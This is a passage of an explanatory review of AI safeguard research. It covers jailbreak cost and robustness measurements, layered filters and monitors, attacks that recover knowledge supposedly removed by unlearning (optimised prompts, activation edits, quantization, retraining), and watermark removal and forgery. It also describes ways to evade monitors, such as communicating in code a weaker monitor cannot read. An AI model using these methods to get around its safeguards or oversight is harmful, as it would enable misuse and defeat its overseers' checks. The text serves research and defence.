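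The result depends heavily on the assumed attacker. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the average spent per jailbreak was $24. The estimate is $206 for the attacker in the formula and $954 for one who skips the first check. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than as absolute amounts. They cover only the provider's charges for queries. A real attacker would also have to build the toolkit, spend time on the attack and perhaps replace accounts the company had closed.

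### What a count of zero means

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, since a higher share would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. But the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would still be more than 300,000 working combinations. Timm and colleagues use similar reasoning to estimate that, if a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol exists, finding it would cost more than $14,200. That estimate applies only to someone who searches the way they did.

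A more important limitation is that none of the 1,500 attacks adapted to the target. Timm and colleagues left out "dynamic attacks", which query a model repeatedly and change in response to its replies, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

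Tests of GPT-5.5 suggest how much this can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model in any area. Earlier in the year, experts at the AI Security Institute had developed one for cyber requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

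The two groups may not have faced the same safeguards. OpenAI updated them after the institute's test, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Some of the difference could therefore come from stronger safeguards. Even so, a model that scores zero on the leaderboard has only resisted a large set of fixed attacks, and an expert might still be able to break it in a day.

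### How long experts need

The institute measures the strength of safeguards by how many hours its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The test is adaptive, because the experts work with the companies and can change their approach as they go. The institute's definition of success is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, because the jailbroken model's answers have to be about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

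The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. It compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older model for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, and the jailbreak worked on 98% of requests. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests.

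This is a large improvement, but it comes from two selected models in one of the best-protected areas. The same report describes a model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for another kind of request. The institute suggests two reasons for such gaps. Companies may build a filter for only one type of misuse, and requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block.

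More capable models weren't much harder to attack. In data from a public contest, the institute found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break is a serious obstacle for a novice, who would probably need far longer, but much less of one for a well-funded group or anyone who can copy a published jailbreak.

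### Results for newer models

The newest results are for less persistent attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public contests and reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail on a single attempt. For chemical misuse, its November 2026 reports give 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they aren't in practice, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. A single failure is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak, and these percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's.

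Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares attacks that use one message with attacks that continue over several. With several messages, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, but it fell for the three Amazon Nova models. An attacker who can send several messages can stop after the first, so by the dominance check the Nova models' higher, single-message figure should count for both attackers.

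The AI Security Institute has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, but these results don't show how well its safeguards work. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the model could do, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### Why layered defences do better

Timm and colleagues credit the success of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI followed with several layers of protection for ChatGPT Agent in July. The AI Security Institute also links the longer times its experts needed to extra layers of this kind. The evidence is circumstantial, because the models differ in their training as well as their filters, but the two groups reached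 the same conclusion using very different attackers. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had himself been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Companies can make the failures less alike by having each layer check something different. An attacker might disguise a request to get past an input filter, but the model still has to interpret the request to answer it, so a monitor of the model's internal activity may detect it. Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's private reasoning, which doesn't have to follow a user's instructions about style and may therefore be harder to disguise.

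The layers can still share a weakness. The institute warns that an attacker may be able to communicate with a capable main model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. In that case, making the main model more capable without improving the monitor would make the system easier to attack.

Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical. They got past every filter they tested, even in combination, and conclude that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. But most of their filters were small classifiers, and the attacker could see each one's confidence score. A company doesn't have to tell users how close they came to getting past a filter. The attacks were also prompt injections, which often look like ordinary office messages and are harder to recognise than instructions for making a biological weapon. Simple filters may well fail against an attacker with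 that much feedback while a company's full set of defences holds up against one with much less. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Much of this protection depends on the company running the model itself. The institute's experts took 20 minutes to jailbreak a model with public weights and five hours to jailbreak a well-defended model that the company hosted. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's account of its tests on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that an attacker can easily reuse one fixed attack for many requests, so even people with little skill can get harmful content from such a model on a large scale.

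## Unlearning

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers hope that unlearning will protect downloadable models better, because a model that no longer refuses still can't give out information it doesn't contain. This only works if unlearning removes the knowledge from the weights. It may only suppress the knowledge, so that the weights still contain it but the model no longer uses it in its answers.

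Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Imagine another world in which it began in 1949, and a second model trained in that world. Unlearning has removed the date if nobody could work out from the weights which model came from which world. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

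Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess. Weights that no longer store the date could still help narrow it down if they contain rough information about when international bodies appeared.

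Attacks should have different results depending on whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. If the knowledge is gone, rewording the question or changing the model's internal signals won't bring it back, so the attacker has to teach it again from the beginning. If the model only suppresses it, an attack may restore it without teaching the model any of it, and a little training on another subject may be enough.

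Suppression is sometimes all a developer needs, but researchers disagree about when. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, suggests that data-protection law may demand removal, while controlling what the model says may be enough for harmful knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts only true forgetting as a meaningful defence against the misuse of hazardous knowledge, and concludes that none of the methods it reviewed achieves it. The disagreement is mostly about access. A company that hosts its model can rely on suppression to some extent, because users can only send the model questions, but a company that publishes the weights can't.

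### How unlearning methods work

Unlearning methods usually need two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should forget, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set covers what it should still know, such as general biology.

Ordinary training reduces a loss of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, so that the correct words become less likely. It tends to ruin the model, because −log p has no upper limit and the training never reaches a natural stopping point. Gradient difference adds a term that keeps the loss low on the retain set:

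L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

Training minimises L. A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but weakens the forgetting. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with one that levels off once the forget-set text is unlikely. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NPO as more stable.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Fang and colleagues give an objective equivalent to

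L = mean over forget set of ‖a(x) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain set of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖²

In this formula, a(x) denotes the activations that a text x produces in a chosen layer, and a₀(x) denotes those the original model produced there. The vector u is random and fixed in advance, and c sets how far training pushes the activations in its direction. The first term drives the activations for all forget-set texts towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activations for other texts as they were in the original model. When an RMU model detects a hazardous topic, it produces gibberish.

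Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. They add that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

### Ordinary and optimised questions

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues used it to compare RMU, NPO and a form of refusal training, all applied to the open model Zephyr-7B. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have refused to respond. The original model scored 64.4%.

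| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading the activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Editing the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Retraining on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The three methods look equally good on ordinary questions. Against the best attack in the table, RMU gives no protection and does worse than refusal training. NPO holds up best, but it lowered the model's score on a broad general-knowledge exam from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. NPO's advantage also disappeared against a slightly larger attack, in which retraining on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the knowledge in all three models.

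The optimised text came from an improved version of GCG, the program that searches for jailbreak strings. Earlier tests had found GCG ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues explain that RMU's noise disrupts the signal that GCG follows, much like gradient masking in image classifiers. They changed the program to look for text that stops the model from recognising the hazardous topic. They optimised the text on only six questions and then used it across the benchmark, so it couldn't contain the answers to the other questions. Once someone with access to the weights has found such text, anyone who can prompt the model can use it.

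More recent attacks need no access to the weights. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each question over up to five rounds, keeping the versions that came closest to revealing the answer. The full search tries 4,220 prompts. They tested the attack on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about invented authors and then make it forget some of them.

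With ordinary questions, an RMU model revealed the answer 0.25% of the time. Sampling 1,000 replies to a fixed attack prompt raised this to 1.75%, and the evolved prompts raised it to 16.5%. For SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the figures were 2%, 45.25% and 60%. Repeatedly sampling a fixed prompt was therefore enough to produce most of the SimNPO model's leaks, while most of the RMU model's leaks required an attack that adapted to the replies.

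These figures may be too high, because the model writing the prompts had access to the hidden answer and could have included hints. The risk is greater on WMDP, where the attacker only has to make the model prefer one of four letters and can keep trying until it does. The success rate there reached 93% against one method. The same attack reached only 31% and 33% against two other methods, so success isn't guaranteed, but a damaged model that picks the same letter whatever the prompt would also resist it.

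In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a similar attack on four unlearning methods. Several had scored above 0.91 on forget quality, which measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forget set matches that of a reference model trained without it. Under attack, models treated with the four methods revealed supposedly forgotten information in 72.8% to 84.3% of replies, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. Asking the plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, so a test that varied the questions without tuning them would have missed the weakness.

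The size of the gap is uncertain. The test covered 40 questions about two authors, and a reply counted as a leak if an automated judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When people checked ten of the judge's decisions, they agreed with seven.

### Attacks on activations and weights

An attacker who has the weights can look for the answer in the model's activations. Łucki and colleagues translated the activations at each layer directly into a choice of A, B, C or D. For RMU, the best layer scored 31.8%, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

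Editing the activations gave the opposite result. The researchers calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, then removed activity in that direction while the unlearned model was running. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, without any change to its weights. Deleting about 0.9% of the weights also raised the score, to 54.0%, and deleting weights is unlikely to give a model new knowledge of biology.

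Routine compression can undo unlearning. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it will run on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

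The rounding rule explains why. With N bits, the gap between permitted values in a group of weights w is

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, the gap is 0.1. If unlearning moved another weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values would round to 0.5 and the change would vanish. Unlearning usually makes small changes like this because larger ones damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3's developers trained the 8-billion-parameter version with a peak rate of 0.0003.

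A larger learning rate, restricted to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings. Rounding the weights is hard to place in a ranking of attackers by knowledge. It requires access to the weights, but a hobbyist who has never heard of unlearning could restore the removed knowledge by accident.

### Further training

In 2025, Che and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested each against five attacks that change only the input and six that tamper with the activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the original model and five of the methods. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a separate test of whether the model can still write long answers fluently.

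| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, looks excellent only when the attacker can't tamper with the model. The retraining attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR, which was designed to resist retraining, withstood eight of the nine retraining attacks. But its answers were barely fluent, so its low score is little evidence that a useful model could be as robust.

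Retraining can also help developers test hosted models that outsiders can't retrain. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned models and intermediate versions. In 64 of them, the better of two kinds of retraining attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. This fell to 60 of the 65 when they added a private attack from the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer can therefore retrain a copy of its own model to get a cautious, though not guaranteed, estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve.

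Biology papers in the training material may have taught the model some of the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some unlearned facts and testing on others. They used facts such as the years of unrelated events, with 628 for retraining and 157 for testing. For facts from the model's original training, models unlearned with RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers all reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

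The 88% is somewhat too high as a measure of how much knowledge came back, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, the retrained model would have scored 88% of that, or about 57%. The attack would have recovered 32 of the 40 points above chance, or 80%. That is still most of the knowledge, and the retraining hadn't supplied any of it.

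### When the attack supplies the answer

Some attacks are strong enough to succeed whether or not the model has the knowledge. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. Someone with the weights can skip the text and feed in lists of any numbers they like, called soft tokens. In a soft-token attack, the attacker picks the desired answer in advance and adjusts the numbers until the model produces it. Earlier studies used such attacks as evidence that unlearned models still contained information they were supposed to have forgotten.

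Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried the attack on seven unlearning methods. They counted how many soft tokens it took to extract each answer about TOFU's invented authors. The averages for the unlearned versions of Llama 2 ranged from 3.06 to 3.40, compared with 2.95 for a version that had been trained on the invented authors and not unlearned anything, and 3.07 for the ordinary Llama 2, which had never been trained on them. Since the attack also extracted the answers from a model that had never learned them, its success against the unlearned versions doesn't show that unlearning failed.

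The similarity alone isn't conclusive, because the counts varied so much between questions that the test could have missed a small difference. The same paper's experiment with random strings is more convincing. One soft token could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. The model could hardly have learned those strings in training, so the information must have come from the attacker.

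A single soft token can hold more information than a random string of 150 characters. With 94 possible characters, such a string contains 150 × log₂ 94, or about 983 bits. In models of this size, one soft token consists of 4,096 numbers, each of which can hold several bits. The attacker is in effect giving the model the answer and then crediting the model for repeating it.

The soft-token attack can't distinguish a model that retains the information from one that never learned it, so none of this shows that the seven methods worked. Chen and colleagues mention that other researchers had already defeated most of them just by rephrasing the questions.

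### Comparing with a model that never knew

The comparison with the ordinary Llama 2 is a useful check on any attack. The tester runs the same attack on the original model, the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge. If A is each model's accuracy after the attack, the share of the knowledge that survived unlearning is roughly

R = (A(unlearned) − A(never trained)) / (A(original) − A(never trained))

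If R is close to 0, the unlearned model does no better than a model never trained on the knowledge, at least under this attack. If R is close to 1, unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. When the original and never-trained models do about equally well, as with soft tokens, the denominator of R is close to zero and the attack provides no evidence either way.

Deeb and Roger checked their attack with made-up birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on some of them. It then scored at most 31.2% on the others, so the retraining revealed very little about them. They also built a model that hid birthdays it definitely knew. Its accuracy was 98% before the hiding and 35% afterwards, and the attack raised it to 83%. The formula then gives an R of about 78%. The attack therefore recovers much of the knowledge a model hides, while adding little to the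 score of a model that has none.

For real knowledge, the never-trained model takes a lot of compute, because it has to be trained from scratch without the relevant texts. Invented facts avoid this extra training but may give misleading results. After unlearning with gradient difference, the attack recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy on the made-up birthdays, compared with at least 88% on facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in a short extra round of training is more superficial and easier to reverse. Models also learn TOFU's facts in an extra round, so a method that passes a TOFU test may still fail to remove what a model learned from the web.

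TOFU has the advantage of already providing a reference model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. Its forget quality metric compares the unlearned model with this reference model on ordinary questions. Running Gupta and colleagues' attack on the reference model too would show how much of their 72.8% to 84.3% reflects retained knowledge and how much comes from hints or lenient scoring.

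Where no such model exists, testers can at least keep the answers out of the attack. For this reason, Che and colleagues required each attack to work on any question.

### Defences against relearning

Several groups have since tried to build unlearning methods that withstand further training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, begin with an explanation of why relearning is so quick. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, and relearning reverses those first. Their analysis suggests that after T steps of relearning, the share of the change that the attacker has reversed along a direction with variance σ² is about

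1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2%. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that concentrates on the low-variance directions.

They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6%. After relearning, a model unlearned with RMU scored 54.6%, and one unlearned with the best version of the new method scored 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This version combined three techniques, and most of the improvement came from an existing one. With only the basic method, MLP Breaking, the score after relearning was 55.8%. Adding the existing technique, which filters high-variance directions out of each training update, reduced this to 37.2%, and adding the new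 technique reduced it further to 31.6%. Without the existing technique, the new one only reduced the score to 52.0%.

The formula also suggests that an attacker could simply train for much longer to get around this defence. With a hundredth of the variance, an attacker would need a hundred times as many steps to reverse 90% of the change. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work in practice, because the training signal along these directions averages out over many examples. They may be right, but someone who is trying to break the defence needs to test the claim.

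An attack's success can also depend on the settings the attacker chooses. RepNoise, an earlier defence, adds noise to a model's harmful activations to make retraining harder. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths against it than against other methods, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model.

Other defences depend on what text the attacker has. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) assumes that the attacker doesn't have the exact forget set and retrains the model mostly on other material. A rival method designed to resist this kind of retraining failed the test, and accuracy on the forgotten questions rose to 58%. The paper's own method, JensUn, did better, and even when the attacker had part of the forget set, retraining recovered little beyond that part. Assuming that the attacker lacks the exact forget set is reasonable for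 someone's private records, but less so for virology, where an attacker can download many of the same papers.

*BLADE* (2026) makes the opposite assumption and retrains its unlearned models on the forget set. A single pass through the data harmed both BLADE and a competing method, so the defence doesn't stop someone who already has the forgotten facts from teaching them to the model again. This result doesn't establish that the model had retained the facts, since a model never trained on them would also learn them from the forget set. The never-trained control would help distinguish retained facts from newly learned ones by showing how quickly such a model learns.

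The published results for JensUn, BLADE and the method of Xiao and colleagues all come from the methods' own designers. As in speaker anonymisation, the people running the attack have little reason to make it as strong as possible.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their filter works in two stages:

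1. A program looks for words on a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the documents in the main training set pass because they contain too few of these terms.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to contain hazardous knowledge.

In a stricter version, the developers skip the classifier and discard every document that fails the word check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

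The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (roughly 2,000 books) of text related to biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers could undo existing defences within several hundred steps or fewer, and Che and colleagues needed no more than 16 steps. The models and attacks differed between the studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the usual unlearned model still has most of its knowledge, because a model that lacked it would take far longer to learn it.

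Other researchers can also use the filtered models as controls that were never trained on the biology. O'Brien and colleagues released them with an unfiltered model of the same design, so a tester can unlearn the biology in a copy of the unfiltered model and run the same attack on the filtered, unfiltered and unlearned models. Unlike TOFU, this would test the unlearning of knowledge from a model's original training.

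Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. The models tested were also fairly weak, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that the filter left in, and this experiment can't rule that out. The tests came from the same team that built the filter, at the AI research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

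An attacker can get round the filter without retraining the model if the prompt contains the missing information or the model can look it up with a search tool. Circuit Breakers helped against this because they interfere with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text came from. But retraining weakens Circuit Breakers, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then gave it the relevant documents.

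## Watermarks in generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "grey" or "overcast". A watermark uses a secret key to influence many such choices in a way that readers don't notice.

In the most widely studied design, the key divides the model's vocabulary into a "green list" and everything else. The model then makes each listed word slightly more likely than it would otherwise be. People who don't know the list use listed words about as often as chance predicts, whereas watermarked text contains too many of them. The detector measures the excess:

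z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words in the text (real systems count tokens), g is the number of those words on the list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list. Chance alone would produce about γT listed words. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference from γT.

### A worked example

Suppose a text has 200 words and the list covers half the vocabulary. By chance, the text would contain 100 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it contains 140, then z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.66.

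Suppose also that the detector flags any text with a z above 4. If each word in human writing had an independent 50% chance of being on the list, the detector would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. Real writing repeats words, so the chances aren't independent, and a careful developer sets the threshold using real human texts.

Detection fails when the number of listed words drops to 128, where z is 3.96. An attacker who has the key can see which words are listed, so they need to replace only 12 of them with unlisted words.

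An attacker without the key has to edit at random. Each word they pick has a 70% chance of being listed, and its replacement has a 50% chance. One edit lowers the count by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average, so it takes about 60 edits to lower it by 12. That many edits gives the attacker only a slightly better than even chance of success. A 95% chance takes about 110 edits, more than half the text. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, makes the same point about Claude's watermark, and adds that so many changes could make the text worse.

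These figures assume that the list never changes, the text stays 200 words long, the attacker never edits the same word twice, and every word has a suitable replacement. The last assumption favors the attacker who has the key, because some words, such as names, have no good substitute.

### Removal and forgery

The attackers described so far try to remove the watermark so that machine-written text passes as human. A forger instead tries to put the watermark on text that the model never wrote. A European Commission (2026) study of marking techniques assesses these two threats under separate criteria. Its "robustness" criterion covers resistance to editing, and its "reliability" criterion includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge.

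Forgery depends much more on the key. In the worked example, a human text has about 100 listed words and needs 129 to trigger the detector. A forger with the key can reach 129 with 29 replacements. Random replacements don't help, because the average number of listed words stays at 100 however many the forger makes.

An attacker without the key can still forge a watermark in two ways. The attacker can collect a lot of watermarked text and work out which words the key favours, or can change the meaning of a genuine watermarked text, which is called piggybacking. If the model wrote that a minister denied taking a bribe, replacing "denied" with "admitted" lowers z by at most 0.14, from 5.66 to 5.52. The detector still flags the text, so the model's developer appears to be responsible for a libel. Piggybacking is easier when a watermark survives editing, so protecting a watermark against removal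 can weaken its protection against forgery.

### The design, the key and the detector

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a tester should assume that the attacker knows a watermark's design but not its key. For example, the attacker would know that the watermark uses a green list and how it chooses the list, but not which words are on it, which the key would reveal.

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies watermarks that record who generated a text and when. It defines two attackers, neither of whom has the key or any feedback from the detector. The first applies generic edits, as in a static test. The second also knows the complete algorithm and can use it to build a practice copy of the watermark, which makes the test adaptive.

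Attackers may also differ in their access to the detector. An attacker may have no access, may be able to submit texts and get yes-or-no answers, or may have full access and see how much each word contributes to the score.

### Would a public detector help attackers?

Most companies keep their detectors private because they worry that attackers would use them. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker would gain from a public detector. It tested the green list and Gumbel-max, a scheme that doesn't use a list.

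In Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding words produce a number r between 0 and 1 for every possible next word. If the model gives a word probability p, the scheme picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). Suppose "grey" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, and "overcast" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.9. Their values are 0.31 and 0.77, so the scheme picks "overcast". Averaged over all possible keys, the scheme picks each word exactly as often as the model would without the watermark. The detector adds up −log(1 − r) for the words in the text. This sum averages 1 per word for human writing and more for watermarked text.

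Milis and colleagues tested removal on 1,000 answers that an open model had written to Reddit questions, and forgery on answers written by people. The detector's threshold allowed one false alarm per 1,000 texts. The attacker either had another model rephrase the text or replaced up to 10% of the words. The table gives success rates for the versions with one key.

| Attack | Watermark | No access | Yes-or-no answers | Full access |
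|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Removal by replacing words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by replacing words | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
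| Forgery by replacing words | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Full access helped attackers a lot, especially forgers, and Milis and colleagues rule out publishing a detector that gives it. Publishing a single score for the whole text would be about as bad, because an attacker could change one word and see how the score moves.

Yes-or-no answers from the detector helped attackers only slightly. With them, an attacker can try increasingly heavy rephrasing and stop as soon as the text is no longer flagged, which changes the text a little less. The answers also raised the success rate of rephrasing by 4 to 11 percentage points in the four versions tested. Rephrasing usually worked without any access, so there was little room for improvement. The success rate of forgery stayed close to chance. A forger could keep submitting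 new texts until one triggered a false alarm, but at this threshold that would take about 1,000 queries on average, and a company could limit the number of queries.

However, these attacks used the detector's answers only to decide when to stop, and an attacker could also use them to undo unnecessary edits. In the worked example, 60 random replacements lower the count from 140 to 128. On average, 21 of them replace a listed word with an unlisted one, 9 do the reverse and 30 make no difference. The attacker can then restore the original words one at a time, leaving each one in place if the watermark still goes undetected. After two passes through the replacements, only 12 remain, which is as few as an attacker with the key would need. This takes fewer than 150 queries in total. The numbers would differ for other watermarks, but undoing edits this way would never leave more replacements than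 the stopping rule alone. The small benefit in the table is therefore a minimum. Limiting queries would also help against this attack, as would giving random answers for texts close to the threshold, which Milis and colleagues suggest but did not test.

They also propose publishing only half of the watermark. The model uses two keys and picks one at random for each word. The company releases a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. In an untouched text, the scores for the two keys should be about equal:

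D = S(public) − S(private) ≈ 0

An attacker who uses the public detector to guide their edits mostly changes the public score. The company privately checks both the combined score and D. A large negative D suggests that someone removed the watermark, and a large positive D suggests that someone forged it.

An attacker who knows about this second check can avoid raising the public score too far. Milis and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to the public half who stopped after pushing the public score past the threshold by a chosen factor. When this attacker forged texts by replacing words, 44.7% of them passed both checks at the attacker's best setting of those tried. Pushing ten times further reduced this to 28.8%, because the imbalance became easier to spot. Milis and colleagues conclude that forgery remains mostly detectable, but this is only just true against this attacker.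 The case for publishing yes-or-no answers from half the watermark is much stronger, at least against forgery.

### Choosing the attack from the published design

Because the worked example uses one fixed list, someone who collects enough watermarked text can discover most of the listed words by counting how often each word appears. Listed words make up 70% of the watermarked text but only 50% of ordinary text, so each appears about 1.4 times as often as usual.

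Many watermarks avoid this by using the key and the few words before each word to choose a new list for it. To learn these lists, an attacker would have to see the same short sequence of words many times. But changing lists also makes the watermark easier to remove, because replacing a word changes the lists for the words after it. If each list depends on the previous three words and an attacker replaces 50 of the 200 words at random, a word keeps its mark only if it and the three words before it are untouched. The probability of that is about 0.75⁴, or 32%, so the excess of 40 listed words falls to about 13, and z falls to 1.8. With a fixed list, the excess would fall only to 30, and z would be 4.24, still above the threshold.

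Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* that an attacker can use a watermark's published design to choose an attack. Their attacker knows the design and has samples of watermarked text, but has neither the key nor a detector. They tried both removal and forgery on each watermark and scored the watermark by the more damaging attack. The table gives results for some of the watermarks on OPT-1.3B, a small open model.

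| Watermark | What determines the favoured words, besides the key | Forgeries accepted | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 100% | 15% |
| KGW-1 | The previous word | 94% | 37% |
| SIR | The meaning of the text so far | 87% | 25% |
| KGW-4 | The previous few words | 5% | 93% |
| SynthID-Text | The previous few words | 6% | 66% |
| SemStamp | The meaning of sentences | 96% | 100% |
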